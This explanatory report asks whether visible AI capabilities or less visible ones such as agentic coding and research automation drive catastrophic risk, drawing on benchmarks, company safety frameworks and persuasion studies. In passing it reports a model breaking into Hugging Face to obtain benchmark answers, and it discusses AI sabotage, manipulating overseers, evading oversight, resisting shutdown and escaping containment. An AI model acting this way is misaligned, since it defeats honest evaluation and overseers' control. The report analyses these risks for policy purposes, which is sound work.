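# Whether the Most Visible AI Capabilities Are the Ones That Drive Catastrophic Risk

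## What makes an AI capability visible, and what makes it dangerous?

Most people know artificial intelligence (AI) as a chatbot that answers questions or a program that makes pictures and video. The companies that build AI also use it to write and repair software, find security holes and run experiments on new AI models, work that few outsiders see. Researchers and commentators disagree about which of these abilities could lead to a catastrophe, and about whether the ones people notice are the right ones to worry about.

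The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) wrote in the TIME essay *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that consumers saw chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry", while researchers were recording steep gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. In June 2023 the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest set of doctoral-level science questions, which were designed so that a web search would not answer them. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 overtook human experts in the relevant fields, and that December its successor o3 improved on o1's scores by 10%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real faults in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year.

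Those scores are now out of date. By September 2026, the best model answered 95.45% of the science questions correctly, according to the testing company Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page. The research group Epoch AI wrote in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that some software projects that take people weeks seemed within AI's reach. Epoch AI also noted that some models still make silly mistakes, such as advising people to walk to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned, though such failures are getting harder to find.

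Lovely worried that the public and policymakers would ignore progress they could not see firsthand, and so would be unprepared for its dangers. Press coverage of o3 seemed to support this worry. Many mainstream news sites did not mention the model in the weeks after its announcement, and several ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Lovely granted that the year's hidden gains might be smaller than the earlier jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Lovely's companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?* (2025), quotes a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers which reported that materials scientists with AI tools discovered 44% more materials. MIT later retracted the paper and TIME cut the reference, so the essay no longer cites a study for its remark that AI may already be speeding up science.

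### Who can see what

An AI capability is visible if ordinary users can see and judge it for themselves, as they can when an AI chats or makes an image. It is less visible if only specialists or company staff can observe or judge it, as when an AI runs machine-learning experiments. Access alone does not make a capability visible, because someone who has never programmed can pay for a coding tool and still be unable to tell whether it has improved the code.

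Salience is a separate property: how strongly a capability draws the attention of the public, investors or governments, regardless of its importance. Visible capabilities tend to be salient, but an obscure one can suddenly become so. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark test. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert found in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (2026) that many people outside the industry had heard of the incident but were unsure what to make of it. They knew AI mainly as a source of fun images and better web searches.

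In an October 2026 post, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *刚刚，Karpathy警告*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy roughly estimated how many people have experienced different levels of AI capability. By his estimate, about 6 billion people have hardly touched a language model, and 1 to 2 billion use free chatbots now and then. Some 20 million use the best commercial models intensively for technical work such as programming and mathematics, and perhaps 5,000 have access to the strongest systems inside the laboratories. The Chinese portal 凤凰网, in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), cautioned that these are Karpathy's own estimates and compared them with a Microsoft finding that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is about a billion people, which fits the lower end of his estimate for users. The figure of 5,000 is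 much harder to check. Karpathy belongs to that group because he joined Anthropic in May 2026, which lends his estimate some authority but is also a reason to treat it with caution.

Karpathy offered three explanations for the split, as 华尔街见闻 reported. First, people who ask a model only small questions never reach its limits. Second, free users, paying users and laboratory staff use different products. The third explanation concerns training. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or whether a proof holds, so rewards in programming and mathematics are easy to produce and reliable. Nobody has an equally clear test for good advice or good prose. Programming also earns more money from businesses, so companies put more staff on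 it. If Karpathy is right, AI is improving fastest in the areas where ordinary users are least likely to look.

### Three ways for progress to stay hidden

"Invisible" covers several situations that call for different remedies.

Some progress is public, but only specialists can judge it. Nearly everything in Lovely's essay is of this kind. OpenAI announced o3 and published its scores, but readers had no way to tell what a rise on a software benchmark meant. Lovely also cited a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The result was public, but hardly anyone outside the field would have known to look it up. METR gave human experts and AI agents (systems that take many steps on their own, using software tools) the same machine-learning problems. The agents did better when both had two hours. The median engineer did better over longer periods, although at eight hours the best agents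 still beat more than a third of the experts.

The audience for such capabilities has grown but is still small. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported in July that ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly users, about one in eighteen, and that only a fraction of those subscribers used agentic coding tools. These tools write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help. Nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most commonly to look up basic information.

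Other progress happens in internal models, which a company uses but has not released. The internal-external gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best public one. One way to express it is with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks; Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI. The journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen (2026) wrote in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months in advance. A delay of weeks hides little unless a great deal can happen in that time. Models can also be partly released. In July 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few trusted organizations, and OpenAI had first offered its Sol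 model only to selected partners.

Insiders expect more of AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, found that 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff may know something others do not. They may also have joined Anthropic because they already believed in rapid progress, and much of their work is the kind AI does best. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

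The last possibility is that nobody, including insiders, can easily read or measure what a model can do. SWE-bench Verified shows how a respected measure can fail. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains that the model receives a body of code and a description of a fault, changes the code, and passes if automated tests then succeed. By early 2026 the top score had reached 80.9% and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In one case the tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned. If none of the flawed problems had a fair solution, a model that had not seen the answers could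 score at most about 84%. The audit also found that some scores were inflated, because every leading model OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, which means that some passes came from having seen the answers. OpenAI stopped reporting the score. Lovely's 72% comes from the same test, and although the rise from 4.4% is far too large for these faults to explain, the exact figure deserves little weight.

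The science questions are saturated, meaning the leading models all score so close to the top that the test hardly distinguishes between them.

Reading a model's own account of its work is also becoming harder. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged its Astra model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. The company said this was unintended and denied that the model's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. Publishing every record of an incident would not by itself make it understandable, because there can be too much to read. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). These difficulties contribute to the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that AI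 research needs and the oversight it gets.

### Catastrophic risk, direct and indirect

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or an irreversible seizure of power. Fraud with a cloned voice, a wave of layoffs, or a chatbot's dangerous medical advice can ruin lives without being catastrophic in this sense. A capability that causes such harms can deserve strict regulation while adding little to catastrophic risk. Lovely describes a worst case that fits the definition, in which a powerful system permanently escapes human control before any smaller incident has prompted governments to act.

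A capability can add to catastrophic risk directly, through what it does. An AI that can break into computer networks is dangerous because somebody may use it to attack a power grid, or because the AI itself may escape the system meant to contain it. A capability can also add to the risk indirectly, by drawing money, firms or states into AI development. ChatGPT is the usual example, since its popularity came before a surge of investment in AI of every kind. The direct risk is the part that would remain if no investor, rival company or government had ever heard of the capability.

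AI research automation is the use of AI to do the work of building better AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. A popular chatbot also leads to more powerful AI, but research automation does so through its own work and would do so even in complete secrecy, so its risk counts as direct. The METR researcher Chris Painter, whom Lovely quotes in *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, compares monitoring AI to a dashboard with a panel for each danger, such as biological weapons or political manipulation. When one reading rises, people can work on that problem. But if the rising panel is the one for AI improving itself, Painter asks, "how can you trust any of the other panels on your dashboard?" A low reading for biological weapons is reassuring only if it will still be roughly accurate next month.

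How much this matters depends on the size of the effect, and two quantities are easy to confuse. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a human researcher's output. Research speed-up is the factor by which AI raises the pace of AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. A team that writes its code twice as fast does not get better models twice as fast if its experiments still have to wait for the same chips. Some evidence suggests that AI research is already speeding up, but a figure for researcher uplift does not show by how much.

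### Three claims in one

Lovely's essay runs together three claims that could be true or false independently:

1. The visible capabilities are not the most dangerous ones.
2. Attention and money follow visibility, not danger.
3. The most important progress is moving out of sight.

The first claim is about the technology. Benchmark scores do little to support it, because a steep rise in software repair scores shows that the skill is improving, but not whether it is more dangerous than, say, persuasive conversation. Lovely wrote in TIME in August 2026 that the risks of AI models "scale with their capabilities", which may well be right in general but doesn't identify a particular capability. To establish the claim, someone has to trace how a particular ability could lead to mass death or loss of control, then compare that path with the ones that start from chat, images and video.

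The second claim is about people, and it could fail even if the first holds. Karpathy's account counts against part of it. If companies assign staff to programming because businesses pay for it, then laboratories direct their money by revenue, toward a capability that most consumers never see. Outside funding and public attention may follow different patterns. The reaction to the Hugging Face incident suggests that a frightening event can draw public attention to a capability even when people aren't familiar with it.

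The third concerns a trend, so a single observation of a gap cannot prove it. Lovely feared in early 2025 that the gap between what the public sees of AI and what it can actually do was widening. Showing that would take the same measurement at several dates, and AI could become more visible in some ways and less visible in others. Since early 2025, coding agents have reached millions of users, making one less visible capability easier to see, while models that write out less of their reasoning have become harder to understand.

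### A starting grid

The table below places five capabilities by visibility and by danger. It is a starting hypothesis, and none of its entries is a measurement.

| Capability | Visibility | Direct catastrophic risk | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | High | Low to moderate | High |
| Images | High | Low | Moderate |
| Video | High | Low | Moderate |
| Agentic coding | Partial: mostly programmers | High | Moderate and rising |
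| AI research automation | Low: mostly company staff | Potentially the highest | Low while it stays out of view |

Images and video rate low on direct risk because a fake picture could kill many people only by deceiving someone who has the means to do so. Chat rates a little higher because a chatbot that drafts emails might also explain how to make a weapon. Agentic coding rates high because an agent that can repair software can often attack it too, and the Hugging Face break-in happened in the real world. The rating for AI research automation follows Painter's reasoning, and it would fall if chip shortages kept the research speed-up small.

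Each row of the grid describes a use of AI, and one model can have several of these uses. A company may sell the same model as a chatbot and as a coding agent, and its researchers may use it to build the next model. If a single advance in training improves all of these uses, a better chatbot is also a sign of progress in the lower rows, and ordinary users can see more of the danger than the grid suggests.

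## Which capabilities could cause a catastrophe, and do chat, images and video count?

AI companies and governments have drawn up their own lists of catastrophic risks, which are a useful check on the grid above. The leading companies each publish a safety framework that names the dangers the company considers most severe and sets thresholds, the capability levels at which a danger calls for stronger precautions. A framework records a company's judgement about its own products and proves nothing by itself, but the people who write it have seen the strongest models at work, including some that the public has not.

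### What companies and governments track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is OpenAI's name for AI research automation. It sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can do the whole job without a person. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model in September, still used the same three categories.

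Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred, to develop a new weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The third threshold covers misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on goals its developers did not intend, in positions where it could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research in fields such as weapons, robotics, energy and AI itself. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber attacks or persuasion, but says its usage policy and other research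 deal with risks outside the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds for cyber attack, manipulation, machine-learning research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company also watches for a model that can understand its own situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control.

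The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian law, uses the same four categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers a wider range of risks, including ordinary crime, unreliable systems and job losses.

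| Document | Biology and chemistry | Cyber attack | AI research automation | Loss of control | Manipulation | Image or video generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Studied, not tracked | No | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes, without tiers | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
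| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, exploratory | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Yes | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Yes | No separate entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly as a tool for crime |

Loss of control and biological or chemical harm are the only dangers that every outside body and company addresses in some form. No company lists image or video generation. The International AI Safety Report discusses fabricated media, but mainly as a means of fraud, blackmail and sexual abuse, which are grave harms on a smaller scale than mass death.

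Chinese researchers have produced a similar list. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Image and video generation is not among them.

These documents classify dangers by harm rather than by product, so the absence of images and video from the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Agentic coding is also missing, but it falls under cyber attack and AI research automation. Chat could fall under biology or manipulation. Manipulation is the only obvious category for images and video.

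### How close each danger is

OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. AI self-improvement, rated in the grid as potentially the most dangerous capability, is the furthest from its threshold in OpenAI's assessment, and Astra did not reach even the High level there. Concern about self-improvement therefore rests more on forecasts than concern about cyber attacks does.

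The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models broke through a simulated company network unaided. The models' safeguards were switched off, and nobody was defending the network. The result is a sign that skill at writing software carries over to attacking it.

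Cyber skill also matters for loss of control, because it may help a model escape confinement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, notes that cybersecurity was the only category in which a high rating triggered safeguards against the model itself rather than its users. This became a practical concern in August 2026. After the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

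Google DeepMind's framework comes close to ranking dangerous capabilities. For each capability threshold, the company recommends how well developers should protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft, using a scale from the research organisation RAND on which higher numbers mean stronger security. The thresholds for weapons, cyber attack and manipulation all get level 2+. A model that has substantially accelerated AI progress gets level 3, and one that could fully automate the work of any team improving AI at Google gets level 4. Google DeepMind reasons that whoever stole such a model could soon build systems far more dangerous than those at the other thresholds.

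The ranking is rough because the levels also reflect who is likely to try to steal the model and what the security would cost. The weapons threshold gets only 2+ partly because the poorly resourced groups that would gain most from the model probably couldn't steal it. Even so, the company asks for its strongest protection for the capability the public is least able to see.

Companies' criteria for what to track can also leave dangers out. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, a capability belongs in the framework only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new in kind, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A slow decline in people's ability to agree on facts would probably fail at least two of these tests, however much damage it eventually did. Companies also largely judge themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis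 of the April 2026 update, welcomed several changes but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### The disagreement over persuasion

OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories. The company dropped that category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the remedies had to come from society at large. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation. The company said in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that it had developed new tests for such manipulation, including tests with human participants.

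The two companies have since moved closer together. Google DeepMind kept its threshold in April 2026 but labels it exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists harmful manipulation but gives it no risk tiers, while the other three categories have three each. OpenAI (2026) also stated that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, remains the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks. So OpenAI now acknowledges manipulation as a risk where it is legally expected to, but still has no level of persuasive ability at which it would hold back a model.

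Part of the difference comes from the documents' thresholds for harm. In the Frontier Governance Framework, severe harm includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A riot set off by false messages could meet the legal standard in the first document but fall far short of OpenAI's own standard in the second.

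The companies also disagree about when to look for the danger. Google DeepMind tries to measure how manipulative a model is. OpenAI argues that many of these risks, such as influence operations, are better handled by monitoring how people use a model after release. Monitoring makes sense if the harm depends mostly on who runs the campaign and how many people it reaches, which no laboratory test can measure. It works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot see what people do with them.

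Google DeepMind's threshold concerns a model that changes people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it, which describes a conversation. A fabricated video that millions of people watch on social media would not obviously count. It could fall under OpenAI's definition, which covers election interference and coordinated campaigns in general.

### How persuasive is conversation?

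Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the largest studies of the question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Participants discussed an issue with a model that argued for one side, and the researchers measured how far the participants' opinions moved. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

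How persuasive the models were depended more on how people trained and instructed them than on their size or whether they tailored arguments to the individual. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. These gains are relative, so a 51% increase would raise a 10-point effect to about 15 points. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, they estimated an average shift of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The methods worked largely by getting models to put more information in their arguments, but they also made the models less accurate.

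These are large effects for political persuasion, and they count against the view that chat is harmless because everyone can see it. A chatbot's power to persuade is much less visible than the chat itself. Trying an ordinary chatbot doesn't show people how persuasive one trained to persuade can be. People also can't easily tell how much a conversation has changed their views, or which of two dozen confident claims are false.

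However, the experiments had favourable conditions. Participants had agreed to take part and had a reason to pay attention, whereas a political campaign must first get people to talk to its chatbot. The experiments also measured answers on a survey scale rather than votes. In a newer study, Google DeepMind (2026) tried to get closer to real behaviour by measuring participants' attitudes before and after the experiment and also giving them a chance to act afterwards. It randomly assigned them to use no AI, talk to a model explicitly steered toward manipulation, or talk to a model without that steering. The study tracked both how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it, since a model capable of manipulation may seldom try it.

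If mass persuasion caused a catastrophe, it would most plausibly be an irreversible seizure of power. A very large number of people would have to talk to the persuasive system, keep their new opinions, and act on them. Rival parties, journalists and other chatbots would have to fail to push back. The winners would then have to make their power permanent, which requires control of courts, police or armies. Persuasive AI helps most with the early steps. Google DeepMind cites the slower pace of such harm, and the possibility of social defences, as reasons not to demand more expensive security for models that cross its manipulation threshold.

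Persuading one person might be enough to cause a catastrophe, if that person controls a weapon, a dangerous laboratory or the safeguards on an AI system. An average over thousands of survey participants is weak evidence of whether this would work on an official with advisers and time to check. An AI that persuades its own overseers to trust it may be more worrying. Anthropic says that once the risk from misaligned AI becomes hard to rule out, a developer would probably need to show, among other things, evidence that its models have no tendency to deceive or manipulate users. Persuading overseers would be part of a loss of control, and it may happen inside a company, where no ordinary user sees the conversation.

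### Biology through a chat window

The strongest case for counting chat as a dangerous capability comes from biology. A person with a little training and bad intentions needs patient help working out why an experiment failed, not an autonomous research agent, and a chatbot can give that help to anyone with an internet connection.

Wide access is essential to the biological threat Anthropic described when it adjusted its security standard in May 2025, in which large numbers of people reach an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's safeguards across the board, than through theft of the model. For AI research automation, it expected the threat to come from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users therefore matters a great deal to the biological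 threat and much less to the sabotage threat.

OpenAI tests the capability directly. It assumes the main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially the knowledge that experienced scientists rarely write down, and the ability to work out why a procedure failed. The table gives Astra's scores on four tests of this kind. Astra refuses many questions on these subjects, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knows.

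| Test | Questions | Expert score used as the threshold | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The most striking result comes from a virology test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects all the true statements and no others. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

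OpenAI counts three of the four tests as above the threshold, but the tacit-knowledge result depends on how it treats refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and OpenAI reaches a score of 90% by adding 16 refusals or incomplete answers. The model might have answered those correctly, but the test cannot show that. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests are close to saturation and may retire them. It calls its High rating precautionary and says studies of people working in real laboratories could still change it.

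For chat to cause a biological catastrophe, several things would have to happen in sequence. The model would have to give correct help that the person could not have found elsewhere, and its safeguards would have to fail. The person would have to obtain the materials and carry out delicate work by hand without being caught. The result would have to spread or kill on a large scale before doctors and public health agencies could contain it. OpenAI's tests provide evidence about the first condition but little about the rest, and a chatbot's written advice cannot remove every practical obstacle. But with very many users, even a small chance that any one of them would succeed deserves attention.

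Everyone can see the chat interface, but most users can't judge the expert knowledge that could make it dangerous. An ordinary user can see that an answer about virology is fluent but can't tell whether it is right. Companies can also partly separate the dangerous knowledge from the interface. Anthropic screens conversations for dangerous content with programs called classifiers, and lets trusted users apply for exemptions. If these measures work, a chatbot can lose much of its usefulness to a would-be attacker without getting worse at what most people ask of it. The grid's rating of low to moderate is reasonable for conversation as such, but would be too low for an unguarded chatbot with expert knowledge of biology.

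More advanced biological threats depend less on chat. OpenAI tested whether Astra could help an expert design something new by giving it tasks that resemble computational research. In one, the model received 5,000 labelled protein sequences from a virus used in gene therapy, along with web search and a system for running Python programs, and had to predict how well 1,100 other variants would assemble into working virus particles. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real results (1 would be a perfect ordering), below the provisional threshold of 0.600. Astra also fell short on the three other current tests of this kind. If a later model passes them, it will be by writing code and analysing data, work that few chatbot users would see.

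### Fabricated images and video

Political campaigns took up AI-made video quickly in the 2026 US midterm elections. Nieman Lab reported a count in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) that put spending on these ads at more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was tiny (less than about $63,000, as implied by these figures). About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party.

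Many of these ads were not seriously deceptive. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) described uses ranging from replacements for stock footage to an invented monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by October 11, and more than 70% of them did not disclose the AI use. None of these figures shows whether the ads changed any votes. The spending reflects how useful campaigns expected the videos to be, and they would otherwise have spent much of it on conventional ads.

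Fabricated video could cause a catastrophe through elections only if it brought to power someone who then ended free elections for good, or helped such a person justify seizing power. The other possibility is a fake that deceives officials in a military crisis, such as a video of a leader announcing an attack. The officials would have to act on it within minutes, before satellites, radar or a phone call could contradict it. Governments already have reasons to distrust a single source, and knowing that AI can fake video should make them more suspicious, though officials might then also dismiss a genuine warning.

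Both paths fit the grid's low rating for images and video, because the fake does damage only through people who already hold power or weapons. In cyber attacks and biology, AI can give someone who already wants to cause harm an ability they lack.

What video models learn about the physical world may matter more than the videos they produce. To produce a convincing clip of a cup falling off a table, a model has to predict how objects move. Developers can use this ability to build simulated worlds for training robots, which is cheaper and safer than training with real machines. Google DeepMind presented its Genie 3 model in 2025 partly as a training ground for AI agents such as robots. Anthropic includes robotics among the fields where automated research could threaten international security or upset the balance of power.

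This route to catastrophe has several steps. The simulated worlds would have to be accurate enough for skills learned in them to transfer to real robots. Manufacturers would have to build capable robots in very large numbers, and a hostile AI or a small group seeking power would have to gain control of them. Armed robots could matter a great deal to such a group, because it would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. But the dangerous capability would then be controlling machines, which only specialists can judge. People who enjoy AI video clips would have little idea that the same technology was training robots.

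### Grave harm that falls short of catastrophe

Chatbots may already have contributed to deaths. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

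If they are, the harm is grave and the visible capability caused it directly, but it still differs from a catastrophe in ways that matter for policy. The cases happen one at a time, to different people, and a company can change its product after the early ones. A pandemic or a permanent loss of control would not allow that. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in Astra's system card, where it reports tests on self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance separately from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework.

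The line is less clear when a product has so many users. If ChatGPT contributed to the death of one in every 100,000 of its 900 million weekly users, a hypothetical rate, the total would be about 9,000 deaths without any single disaster. OpenAI's legal framework counts deaths and damage "arising from a single incident", so deaths spread across thousands of separate conversations would not meet that part of its definition, even if the total were far above 50. Deaths from drugs and road traffic are also scattered, and public health agencies can see their scale only with good statistics. For chatbots, that would require systematic data on what happens to users, which lawsuits over individual cases cannot supply.

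## Do visible and less visible capabilities improve together?

One objection to the grid in the first section is that the same model often appears in several rows, so a better chatbot may be a sign that less visible capabilities have improved too. If so, the contrast between visible and less visible capabilities matters much less.

The objection holds only if visible and less visible capabilities improve together, and the visible ones still have enough room to improve that people notice. Much of the evidence on the first condition comes from Epoch AI's work on the ECI, its single capability score.

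### How the ECI works

Epoch AI built the index because benchmarks stop being useful once models score near the top, as has happened with the doctoral-level science questions. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the older example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies have stopped reporting the result.

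The ECI combines many such tests into one scale, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Some models have been run on both an older, easier test and a newer, harder one, and their results show how much harder the newer test is. With enough of these overlaps, Epoch AI can compare two models that have no test in common. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index now uses 41 benchmarks. It also discloses that Google DeepMind funded the *Rosetta Stone* paper and that some DeepMind safety researchers helped write it.

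The mathematics comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b is the benchmark's steepness. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

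Steepness determines how quickly scores change around that midpoint. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together by finding the values that best fit the observed scores. It does not use release dates or computing power. The scale has no upper limit, and its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162.5, some 12 points above GPT-5, which was released ten months earlier.

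Epoch AI treats a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends partly on which S-shaped curve is used. A different curve would stretch some intervals and shrink others, so the order of the models is more reliable than the exact distances between them.

### What the general factor covers

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which makes it possible to summarise so many tests with a single number. Epoch AI ranked models on several benchmarks and compared the rankings. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as another coding test would.

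That supports the objection, but differences in release date inflate the correlations. Newer models are better at nearly everything, so scores on almost any two tests will correlate if the models span enough years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's tests, which cover models from 2019 to 2025, and notes that benchmarks limited to recent models might rank them less consistently.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the benchmark scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive and fairly similar weight in it, so it looks like general capability.

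Most of what remained was consistent with noise, but a second component was on the border of statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) later found a similar pattern, with most generations of Claude doing better on software tests than their general score predicted. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, because the math scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores.

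Researchers disagree on how many factors there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to test sets that were too narrow to reveal the full structure.

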